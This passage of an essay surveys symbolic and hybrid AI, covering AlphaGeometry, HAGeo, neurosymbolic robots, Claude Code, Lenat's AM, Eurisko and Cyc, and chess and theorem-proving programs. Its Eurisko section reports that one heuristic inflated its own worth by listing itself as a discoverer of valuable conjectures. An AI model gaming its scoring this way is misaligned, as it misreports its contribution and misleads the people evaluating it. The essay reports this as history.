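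The language model suggests which points to add, since there are endless possibilities and few of them help. It is a learned heuristic, like the one AlphaGo used to choose moves. To train it, DeepMind generated random diagrams, had the engine deduce facts about them, and treated each fact as a theorem with a proof. When a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, the model could learn from it when to add a point. About 9 million of the 100 million synthetic proofs in the training set involved such points.

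A poor suggestion wastes time but shouldn't lead to a false proof, because the engine has to justify every step. In practice, this depends on the engine being programmed correctly. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* that one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs is wrong, because its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it.

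### The same problems without a neural network

DeepMind tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022. The average contestant would have solved 15.2 of them, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9.

| System | Neural network | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction engine alone | No | 15 |
| Wu's method alone | No | 15 |
| Engine, with fixed rules for adding points | No | 18 |
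| Engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 announced, 24 after the correction |
| Engine, with points added at random | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 30 |

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published in 1978, turns geometry into algebra. Take the theorem that a triangle drawn in a semicircle has a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at $(-r, 0)$ and $(r, 0)$ and the third corner at $(x, y)$. The corner lies on the circle, so

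$$x^2 + y^2 - r^2 = 0$$

The angle there is a right angle if $(x+r)(x-r) + y^2 = 0$. Multiplying this out gives the same equation, so the theorem is true. In harder problems, the program divides the polynomial for the conclusion by those for the assumptions. If the remainder is zero, the theorem is true, except possibly in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

DeepMind had reported that Wu's method solved only ten of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, ran it again on a laptop and solved 15, all but one of them within five seconds. The software could not express four of the problems, and it ran out of memory within five minutes on the other 11. Running Wu's method alongside the deduction engine brought the total to 21. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems that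 AlphaGeometry had failed to solve, so Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27. The correction to AlphaGeometry's score would reduce this to 26 unless Wu's method also solves the affected problem.

HAGeo, by Duan and colleagues, replaces the language model with a few hand-written heuristics. It calculates coordinates for the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as three lines that meet at one point or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. It adds some of these points and runs the deduction engine. If it finds no proof, it tries again with a different selection, up to 4,096 times. It solved 28 problems on ordinary processors, without a neural network. Even adding points at random solved 25, one more than AlphaGeometry's corrected score.

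Part of the improvement came from a better engine, which is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing learned suggestions with hand-written ones. Still, it shows that a learned component can look essential because nobody has tried hard enough to replace it. DeepMind had tested a hand-written substitute, but it used only fixed rules for adding points and solved 18 problems.

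Duan and colleagues also tested the systems on 409 competition problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty. HAGeo solved 64.3% of them with 2,048 attempts per problem, and AlphaGeometry solved 43.3% with a roughly comparable amount of search. Quadrupling HAGeo's attempts raised its score only to 70.2%. It solved 92.5% of the easiest group but two of the 22 hardest problems, so the combinatorial explosion still limits it.

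These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 30 problems were ones that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the original system solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000, and its successor 84%. In July 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, including the geometry problem. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a geometry engine. HAGeo solved the same geometry problem much faster, in under 20 seconds, but it can't attempt the other five.

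### Robots and the Tower of Hanoi

Robotics is a broader test of hybrids because a robot has to see and move as well as reason. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus reports on a February 2026 study by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. They compared a hybrid with two vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions directly into movements. In the hybrid, neural networks recognise patterns and a symbolic planner works out the sequence of moves.

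The task was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of blocks from one place to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded in 95% of attempts and the better VLA in 34%. With four blocks, which the systems had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and neither VLA completed the task. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

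A standard tower of $n$ blocks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three blocks and 15 for four. A longer task gives a robot more chances to drop something. If every move is equally likely to fail, the better VLA's 34% success rate over 7 moves would become about 10% over 15, and the hybrid's 95% would become 90%. The VLAs' complete failure with four blocks suggests that they had not learned to plan for a taller tower, although 10% and zero are hard to tell apart in a small number of attempts. The planner could handle the taller tower because the rules are the same for any number of blocks. The hybrid's drop to 78% probably came from errors in perception or movement.

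*Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) had reported a similar result about six months earlier. The purely neural systems it tested failed at the puzzle even after 500 demonstrations, while a hybrid did well with as few as five.

The Tower of Hanoi suits a symbolic planner especially well because its rules can be stated in a sentence and never change. Marcus acknowledges that the Tufts system was built for this purpose and that a general system would have to work out what each new situation requires. The hybrid in *NS-VLA* (2026) had a smaller lead on a more varied set of long robot tasks. Once the robot had finished the first step, the hybrid completed 57.9% of tasks, compared with 40.9% and 25.0% for two types of neural system. Its symbolic level also learned from demonstrations, so its planning was not hand-written.

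A learned system has since managed the four-piece puzzle. *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026) describes a robot that learned a model of how actions change the scene by playing, then used the model to plan. On a real four-disk tower, it achieved 100% task progress by combining moves it had observed. This suggests that the VLAs in the Tufts study failed because they lacked planning, which doesn't have to come from hand-written symbols. The result doesn't show that the robot could handle a taller tower than it had practised on.

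### Whether Claude Code is a hybrid

Marcus made a bolder claim in 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he pointed to a 3,167-line section of conventional code with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He described it as largely one big if-then structure inside a deterministic loop, and said McCarthy, Minsky and Simon would have recognised it at once. He concluded that Claude Code is neurosymbolic and that this, rather than scaling, is why it is better than earlier systems.

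Claude Code combines a neural network with conventional code, but so does almost every product that uses a language model. Even a web page that sends a question to a model and displays the answer needs some if-then code. One reader who agreed with Marcus commented that OpenAI had already used simple text matching to check GPT-3's output for forbidden content. By that standard GPT-3 was also a hybrid, yet in 2022 Marcus used it as a leading example of what was wrong with deep learning. If both systems are hybrids, that can't explain why Claude Code is so much better than GPT-3.

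Asking what the symbolic part of a system does is more informative than counting its branches, because the count doesn't show how much of the work they do. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine contains knowledge of geometry and carries out nearly every step of the proof. In Claude Code, the language model decides what program to write, and most of the surrounding code manages the model's access to files, tools and the user.

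Marcus has a better argument when he points out that an agent uses symbolic AI whenever it runs code. A compiler and a set of tests are exact, rule-based programs, and the agent can use them to find errors in its work. This feedback is probably very useful. But Marcus doesn't compare the same model with and without the surrounding software, or the same software with a newer and an older model, and both comparisons would be needed to show that the feedback matters more than the model.

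He says Claude Code still makes plenty of mistakes and calls its symbolic code a mess. He thinks hybrids like it are only a starting point for systems with explicit knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

### Objections to hybrids

Sutton's bitter lesson leads him to oppose hybrids too. Nautilus reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told European leaders that further investment in symbolic methods would be a "huge mistake", like investing in combustion engines in the age of electric cars.

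Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual technical worry is that training relies on calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. A rule that returns only "true" or "false" usually gives the same answer after a small change, so it doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

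There are ways around this. Logic tensor networks give each statement a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1, so a small change has a visible effect. DeepMind avoided the problem in AlphaGeometry by training the language model separately from the engine, which needed no training. Hybrids are therefore possible, but Sutton doubts that they will keep up as computing power grows. The olympiad results give him some support, since general models now write geometry proofs without an engine.

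Sun expects that as learned models become richer, systems throughout AI will need symbols less, and people will use symbols mainly to specify and check what those systems do. Sun compares symbols to traffic lights. A human driver can't track every car, pedestrian and patch of ice at a junction, so the light reduces the situation to red, yellow or green. Self-driving cars that shared detailed models of the junction could do without the light, but pedestrians would still need it, and so would the engineers and lawmakers who decide what the cars may do.

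The traffic light comparison fits translation and vision better than mathematics. A traffic light leaves out most of what is happening at a junction, but a formal description of a geometry problem can include everything relevant, so exact reasoning from it loses nothing. Sun himself accepts that machines will keep using symbols where they help computation.

### What remains without the network

A hybrid supports the case for non-learning systems only if it still works without its network, or if people can replace the learned part by hand. Geometry systems meet this condition, since the symbolic engine alone solves half of the 30 problems and HAGeo, which adds hand-written heuristics, solves 28. HAGeo is one of the best recent results for AI without machine learning.

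However, HAGeo can't start on a problem until a person or a neural network has translated it into a formal language. When Duan and colleagues assembled their larger test, only about half of the problems they tried fit that language. GPT-4o, a language model, correctly translated fewer than a fifth without help, and people corrected the rest by hand.

The other hybrids fail the test because they depend on machine learning. Without its networks, the Tufts robot's planner would have the rules of the puzzle but not the locations of the blocks or a way to pick one up. Without its model, Claude Code could not write a program. Symbols can still greatly reduce the amount of learning a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, told Scientific American that a neural network needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy. Her hybrid needed a tenth as many,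 and it reached 92% with 7,000. But its network still had to learn from those examples how to recognise the objects.

Hybrids therefore show that symbols can be valuable parts of a capable system, but they provide little evidence that symbols would be enough on their own, except in subjects such as geometry, where people can state the problem exactly before the program starts. Even there, success hasn't made the program more general. HAGeo's heuristics for choosing midpoints and intersections don't help with the algebra problems in the same competition.

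## Cyc: forty years of writing common sense down by hand

Geometry has few enough rules that people can write them all down. Douglas Lenat spent most of his career trying to do the same for common sense, the knowledge that everyone has but rarely states. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), began in 1984 and is the largest test so far of whether people can enter general knowledge into a machine by hand. Lenat chose this laborious method because two of his earlier programs had made discoveries on their own but then stopped producing new ones.

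### AM and Eurisko

AM, the "Automated Mathematician", was Lenat's 1976 doctoral project. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a record with up to 25 slots for things like its definition, examples and "worth", a number rating how interesting it was. AM kept a list of tasks, each with scored reasons for doing it, and always did the task with the highest total score. The heuristics then filled in slots, created concepts or added tasks. For example, if AM found very few examples of a concept, one heuristic added a task to look for a looser version of it.

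Another heuristic dealt with extremes. If $f$ is an interesting function and $S$ is an extreme set of its outputs, AM should study

$$f^{-1}(S)$$

which means all the inputs that produce those outputs. Let $f$ be the function that counts a number's divisors. At the low end are numbers with exactly two divisors, such as 7, and these are the primes. At the high end are numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied these as a young man. AM reached both concepts, and it also came up with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It did not prove anything, and Lenat supplied the familiar names as he watched its output.

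AM then stalled. Lenat estimated that each discovery used about 24 heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries could not be much larger than the number of heuristics. The program moved on to trivial arithmetic and finally printed a warning that no task on its list had a priority above 200.

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They also noticed that AM had benefited from storing mathematical concepts as short Lisp programs. A small change to a Lisp function often gives another meaningful function, but a small change to a heuristic usually gave nonsense.

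Other researchers could not check this account properly, because Lenat had not published the code and his thesis described many of the heuristics vaguely. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no automated super-mathematicians followed.

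Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could invent, score and discard them. He designed a new language for it in which small changes to a heuristic usually made sense. Eurisko contained no neural network, but it learned by changing its rules in response to results, so it fits only the looser reading of "without machine learning".

Eurisko became famous through Traveller, a role-playing game set in space. At a tournament in July 1981, each entrant designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. A ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten values each, which allowed about $10^{50}$ designs. Eurisko simulated battles and adjusted its concepts afterwards. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* gives the example of energy guns, which became less attractive once the simulations showed that armour could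 easily stop them.

Most rivals brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, of which 75 were slow and heavily armoured and carried many small missiles. In a typical round it lost about 15 ships and its opponent lost 5. At that rate the opponent would have no ships left after four rounds, while Eurisko's fleet could last more than six, so most opponents resigned within minutes. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a different fleet. He stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he won a third time.

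Eurisko won with Lenat's help. Every morning he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The runner-up in 1981 had a broadly similar fleet, so a person could find the same weakness in the rules. *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a forum post, sensibly proposes checking whether well-known methods would have won too.

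Eurisko's freedom to rewrite itself also caused trouble. One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum worth because, as Lenat eventually discovered, it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. He had to put part of the code where the program could not modify it. In the end Eurisko stopped making new discoveries, as AM had, because its rules for inventing heuristics were limited too.

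### Priming the pump

Lenat concluded that people keep having new ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous store of ordinary knowledge. A doctor who knows something about war might think of surrounding an infection as an army surrounds a town. In a 1994 WIRED interview, *CYC-O*, he said that in about 1983 he saw almost every branch of AI blocked by the same problem, a lack of common sense. He liked to tell the story of a medical expert system that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because of its reddish spots.

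Lenat's plan had three stages. Staff would first enter enough common sense by hand for Cyc to understand ordinary text. Cyc would then learn mostly by reading and by asking people questions. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would run experiments of its own. Lenat compared the manual stage to priming a pump. He believed that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge can learn very little.

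The team began by encoding encyclopedia articles but soon decided this was the wrong material, because encyclopedias leave out what their readers already know. One early test was a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Understanding them requires knowing that people die only once, that the two men had been enemies, and that a general may still mourn a rival. By 1995 the project had taken about 100 person-years of work, and Lenat counted roughly a million handcrafted axioms about 100,000 concepts in *CYC* (1995).

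Lenat was unusually willing to give dates. The forecasts in the table come mainly from Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a long history of the project.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff will encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles | 1993 | The team switched to knowledge that encyclopedias omit |
| 1989–90 | Cyc will know enough to learn mainly by reading | 1995 | Staff were still entering knowledge by hand |
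| 1989 | Nobody will think of having a computer without Cyc | About 2000 | Cyc remained a specialist product |
| 1995 | Cyc will start learning by reading and discovery | 2005 | In a 2006 report, about half of the sentences it took from text were correct |
| 1997–98 | There will be a generally intelligent machine | 2020 or 2025 | No public evidence shows that Cyc became one |
| 2001 | Cyc will have 100 million assertions, about what a typical person knows | 2007 | It had about 30 million some 15 years later |
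| 2001 | Cyc will have learned everything humanity knows | 2011 | It did not |

Lenat predicted how much work Cyc would take much better than he predicted what it would achieve. In 1986 he estimated that finishing it would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. By 2017 the project had used about 2,000 person-years and accumulated some 24 million rules and other assertions, almost a hundred times his minimum, but Cyc still could not teach itself by reading.

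### One fact and one rule

An assertion in Cyc is a statement in a formal language called CycL. In simplified notation, a fact and a rule might look like this:

1. died(Napoleon, 1821)
2. IF died(x, y) AND z is later than y, THEN NOT alive(x, z)

Suppose someone asks whether Napoleon was alive in 1830. Cyc looks for a rule that could answer this and finds rule 2. It substitutes Napoleon for x and 1830 for z, finds the year 1821 in fact 1, checks that 1830 is later and answers no. It can also print the steps. Nobody had to enter a separate fact about 1830, and the same rule works for everyone else who has died.

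Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, so a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. Facts can also conflict because they belong to different times, places or beliefs. Cyc keeps such facts in separate contexts, which its developers call microtheories. "Ronald Reagan is president" holds in the context of the United States in 1985 but not in 1995. Jesus is the son of God in a context for Christian belief, but not in one for Islamic belief, where he is a prophet and God has no son. Both contexts can inherit shared beliefs, such as the existence of one God, from a more general context above them. Separate contexts let Cyc hold contradictory statements without deducing nonsense from them, and let a human reader see which beliefs an answer depends on.

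But the contexts became hard to manage. By 2010 the research version had more than 20,000, some of them 50 levels deep in the hierarchy, and even a trained specialist could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat separated the problem of how a machine can draw conclusions at all from the problem of how it can draw them quickly enough. Formal logic solves the first, because a mechanical procedure can derive whatever follows from a set of statements. It doesn't solve the second, because combinatorial explosion makes a general procedure very slow when there are millions of statements.

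Cyc's developers therefore added specialised reasoners, each fast at one type of problem. One might handle categories that exclude each other, quickly ruling out that anything is both a person and a prime number. When a reasoner makes progress, it posts the result in a shared workspace for the others to use. Cyc had two such reasoners in 1986, about 20 in 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. The general theorem prover slowed the system down, so the developers switched it off in 2010.

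This was good engineering, but it still depended on experts. When Cyc ran out of time on a question, staff often asked an expert how they would solve it and wrote the expert's shortcuts into the system. Cyc's designers had hoped that general knowledge would free them from the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, but they needed expert interviews to make that knowledge usable.

### What an assertion costs

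Liu puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. The averages are

$$\frac{30{,}000{,}000}{2{,}000} = 15{,}000 \text{ assertions per person-year}$$

$$\frac{\$200{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000{,}000} \approx \$6.67 \text{ per assertion}$$

A person working 1,800 hours a year would have to write an assertion about every seven minutes to produce 15,000. But Cyc's developers estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including getting the knowledge from a person and testing the result. At that speed, 2,000 person-years would yield only 2.7 million rules, even if the staff did nothing else. Most of the 30 million assertions must have been much easier to produce.

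Many of the entries were simple facts. An analyst with little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour into a database of terrorists and attacks that Cycorp, Lenat's company, built on Cyc. Software also helped to extract statements from text. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, by Lenat and Marcus (2023), says that people checked every axiom before it went into Cyc. However, checking a statement takes less work than thinking of it.

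Assertions also differ enormously in value. Suppose Cyc has a list of 10,000 kinds of animals and plants. Stating separately that no mouse is a moose, no moose is an oak and so on would take nearly 50 million assertions. One general rule could replace them all: two groups have no members in common unless one includes the other. Counting assertions would make the version with 50 million seem to contain far more knowledge, although both versions allow the same conclusions.

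The average cost per assertion fell. By about 2002 the project had spent $60 million on roughly 1.5 million assertions, or $40 each, and the later ones cost about $5 each. Lenat's theory predicts this fall, because a system that knows more should be easier to teach. Liu suggests a more mundane explanation, that later assertions often came from customers' business rules, which somebody had already written down.

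At about $100,000 per person-year, a rule that takes 80 minutes to write costs about $74. Lenat estimated that a typical person knows a hundred million such rules. Writing that many would cost $7.4 billion and take 10,000 people a little over seven years. A large technology company could pay for that before the mid-2030s, so money is a weaker objection to Cyc than it looks. The case for Cyc depends on whether a system with that many rules would do what Lenat expected.

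### Customers but no scores

*One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its internal technology. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation that drains fluid from around the heart), and Cyc was supposed to find suitable patients and explain why it chose each one. Lenat said at the time that Cyc was essentially done and that most of what remained to add was specialist knowledge.

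Cyc also cleaned up lists of drug names for a pharmaceutical company and helped intelligence agencies look for terrorist threats. Six months before the anthrax letters of 2001, it reportedly suggested that someone might send anthrax through the post. For a scenario about the Hoover Dam, it also suggested an attack by 1,000 dolphins carrying explosives. Nobody published a full list of its warnings, so it is impossible to tell whether the anthrax warning was insight or luck.

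The clinic project is the best evidence that Cyc's general knowledge was useful. Lenat said in 2019 that the project needed about 120,000 new assertions, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in Cyc before the project. If that's right, Cyc avoided some of the work that R1's developers had to do for each new kind of computer. But judging how much the general knowledge helped also requires knowing how many of the old assertions were essential to the answers, and how well a conventional medical database would have done. Some former employees have written online that simpler software might have given customers much of the same benefit.

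Cyc has no published scores on the standard tests that could settle such questions. Lenat often recommended one of them, the Winograd schema challenge, and argued for years that a machine would need common sense like Cyc's to pass it. A typical item reads: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The program has to decide who "they" are, and the answer changes if "feared" becomes "advocated". By 2019, neural language models were getting about 90% of the original items right.

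### Too little knowledge, the wrong form or too few outsiders

The simplest defence of Lenat's theory is that Cyc never had enough knowledge to start learning. This is hard to test because the amount required kept changing. In 1991 the threshold was about 10 million facts. In 2001 Lenat gave 100 million as the amount a typical person knows, and in 2015, when Cyc had about 15 million, he said it was 95% of the way there. Cyc later reached 30 million, which is more than the 1991 and 2015 thresholds but less than a third of the 2001 figure. Its size has doubled about every six years, and at that rate it would reach 100 million around 2032, so a supporter could argue that it needs more time. But if the theory is right, Cyc should have become noticeably better at learning from text as it grew from one million assertions to 30 million, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

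Another explanation is that logical statements are the wrong form for most of what people know. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but took Cyc's history as a sign that logic alone is not enough. In one early mistake, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because staff had told it that bronze remains bronze when it melts but had not thought to add that a statue must keep its shape. Adding that rule would correct this error, but staff have no list of missing rules and have to notice each one before they can add it.

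This problem was worst in reading. To translate an English sentence into CycL, a program has to work out which meaning of each word fits, and that requires the common sense that reading was supposed to provide. Lenat expected a hand-entered store of knowledge to solve this circular problem. Language models solved it without one by training on huge amounts of text, and Lenat and Marcus themselves judged that such models often understood language better than Cyc did. This is strong evidence against Lenat's belief that a system can't learn common sense from scratch. It is weaker evidence against logic as a way of storing knowledge, since Cyc's format might have been adequate and only hand entry too slow.

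Cyc was also isolated. Lenat never released the code for AM or Eurisko, and it was found in a Stanford archive only after he died in 2023. Cycorp published a small part of Cyc, called OpenCyc. According to the forum LessWrong, OpenCyc had about 240,000 concepts and 2 million assertions in 2012. The company withdrew it in 2017 and closed the version for researchers about two years later. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained that no systematic evaluation of Cyc existed and that even examples of its common-sense reasoning were scarce.

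Secrecy may have let mistakes last longer than they would have in an open project. One former employee described programmers writing special-purpose code late at night to make a demonstration work, while Lenat believed that Cyc had derived the answer from general principles. Outside testers might have caught that. But isolation can't be the main reason Cyc failed to learn, because Cycorp's own staff had access to the whole system and a strong incentive to make it read. Cyc's failure to read explains more, because it directly blocked the second stage of the plan, on which all the later forecasts depended.

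### Joining Cyc to a language model

Cyc's defenders can fairly say it was not a commercial failure. Cycorp outlived nearly all the expert-system companies of the 1980s, and Lenat said it made a profit and stayed out of debt. But commercial work slowed the research. In 2005 Lenat estimated that perhaps half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go, so the figure of 2,000 person-years may overstate the effort that went into general intelligence.

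Their more ambitious reply is that language models have the opposite weakness. Lenat and Marcus list 16 things a trustworthy AI should be able to do, such as explain its answers, weigh arguments for and against, and take back a conclusion when it learns something new. According to VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades long symbolic AI project*, they think most of these abilities depend on "knowledge, reasoning and world models", which language models handle badly. Cyc was built for these tasks, and its chains of reasoning show where an answer came from. Language models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, but a model's explanation may still not match how it reached its answer.

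So Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc with a language model. The model would translate between English and CycL and suggest new assertions. Cyc would check the model's statements against its knowledge base, deduce further consequences, and supply true statements for the model's training. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus describes the paper, Lenat's last, as a call to reconcile the symbolic tradition with language models.

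The proposal is plausible, but the paper does not report a test of it. A test would need to show that a model makes fewer mistakes with Cyc than with a search engine or a conventional program for checking its work. The system would also be a hybrid, because a neural network would do the reading that Cyc's developers had been trying to achieve since 1984. Without the network, people would again have to translate the world's knowledge into CycL themselves.

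## Whether one-task systems add up to general ability

Lenat tried to give Cyc some knowledge of everything, but the most celebrated programs without machine learning each did one thing extremely well. Critics have argued from these programs that general ability must be far off, because each existing system performs one kind of task and its skill doesn't carry over to others.

Critics have aimed this argument at learned systems as well as hand-written ones. Cropper and Dumančić used AlphaGo as their example. Brooks made a similar point in 2017 about neural networks that caption photographs. A person who says that a photo shows people playing frisbee can also tell you what shape a frisbee is and roughly how far someone can throw it. The captioning networks of the time could only write captions, though we tend to assume that a program that produces the same caption can answer those questions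 too.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the argument more precise in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and argued that great skill at one task is no evidence of it. Designers can produce almost any level of skill at one task by supplying enough knowledge or training data, so a chess program's strength mostly reflects how much work people have put into chess.

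Even if the argument's observation about existing systems is right, its forecast could be wrong, because a new method might not share the limits of the old ones.

### Chess with and without learning

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. Its 480 chess chips could examine about 200 million positions per second. The program explored moves and replies, typically about 12 turns deep (six by each player), and went further when a line contained forcing moves such as checks. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula of the form

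$$E = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

where each $f_i$ is a feature of the position and $w_i$ is its weight. With invented numbers, an extra knight might add 3 points and a well-placed rook 0.3, while an exposed king might cost 1, for a total of 2.3. The real formula had about 8,000 features, and the developers set most of the weights by hand. They also gave the machine a book of openings and tables of perfect play for endings with few pieces. A small part of its knowledge came from data, since a summary of 700,000 games by strong players influenced its choice of opening moves.

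Almost none of this would have helped Deep Blue play Go. The chips had the chess pieces' moves built into their circuits, and the features, openings and endgame tables were all specific to chess. The search procedure would have carried over, but it is much less useful in Go because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four turns ahead means about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Nobody had a good formula for scoring Go positions either.

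Even chess programs have since stopped relying on hand-written knowledge. Stockfish, a free program that volunteers have developed since 2008, is one of the strongest chess players in the world. For 12 years it scored positions with a formula like Deep Blue's, with terms for features such as pawn structure and king safety. Programmers wrote the terms and tuned many of the weights by having versions of the program play each other.

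In 2020 the developers added a small neural network to do the scoring. Yu Nasu had designed this type of network two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square in relation to the king. Most moves change only a few of these inputs, so the program can adjust its previous totals instead of recalculating everything. This makes the network fast enough for a deep search on an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network on positions that the older Stockfish had scored by looking several moves ahead. The network therefore learned partly from the hand-written formula, but was trained to predict what a search from each position would find.

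The network made Stockfish roughly 80 to 100 points stronger on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A player with an advantage of $D$ points should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

per game on average, counting a draw as half. With 80 to 100 points, that is 61% to 64%. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written formula. The search is still hand-written, so Stockfish is now a hybrid.

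Stockfish is also still a one-task system, because a network trained on shogi can't score a chess position. But people adapted the network's design from shogi to chess in two years, since they only had to change the inputs and retrain it. DeepMind had gone further in 2017 with AlphaZero, which used a single learning procedure to master chess, shogi and Go, with a separately trained network for each. Skill at one game did not transfer to another in either case, but learning greatly reduced the work people had to do for each new game.

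### A theorem that people could not prove

In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. The best-known candidate came in 1996, from a program called EQP that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It settled a question that the mathematician Herbert Robbins had asked in the 1930s about the equation

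$$n(n(x+y) + n(x+n(y))) = x$$

If $+$ means "or" and $n$ means "not", the equation is true in ordinary logic. Robbins wanted to know whether all the other laws of "or" and "not" follow from this equation and the rule that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, and his students worked on the problem but couldn't solve it.

EQP replaces equals with equals. For example, from $a+b=c$ and $(a+b)+d=e$ it can derive $c+d=e$. It starts with the known equations and the assumption that the desired conclusion is false, and keeps combining them until it reaches a contradiction. It throws away equations that are too long, because otherwise their number would grow too fast. The mathematician Steve Winker had already proved that the answer to Robbins's question is yes if there are always two elements $c$ and $d$ with $n(c+d) = n(c)$. EQP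 ran for about eight days and proved that such elements always exist.

EQP is much less specialised than Deep Blue. For it to work on another algebra problem, a person only has to type in different equations and choose settings such as the maximum length. But EQP handles only problems that consist of equations, and solving Robbins's problem did not make it better at the next one. It also depended on Winker to find a target it could prove.

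### SAT solvers, and the claim that they are general

SAT solvers are the best example of a general method that doesn't use machine learning. SAT, short for "satisfiability", is the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. The conditions are called clauses, and examples include "A or B" and "(not A) or C".

Suppose the clauses are "A or B", "not A or C" and "not A or not C". A solver might try making A true. The second clause then requires C to be true, and the third requires it to be false. The solver traces this contradiction back to its choice of A, adds the clause "not A" and undoes the choice. A is now false, so the first clause requires B to be true, and the problem is solved. In a large problem, one new clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations that the solver would otherwise have to try. Programmers call this "clause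 learning", but it is not machine learning in the usual sense, because each new clause follows logically from the old ones rather than being a generalisation from data.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5. Can you colour every whole number from 1 to $n$ red or blue so that no triple has only one colour? They made a variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each triple needs two clauses, and those for 3, 4 and 5 are

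$$(x_3 \lor x_4 \lor x_5) \land (\neg x_3 \lor \neg x_4 \lor \neg x_5)$$

The first clause requires at least one red number and the second at least one blue one. A suitable colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825. The numbers up to 7,825 have $2^{7825}$ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits, which is too many to check one by one. Heule's team split the problem into about a million parts, and 800 processors solved them in two days. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

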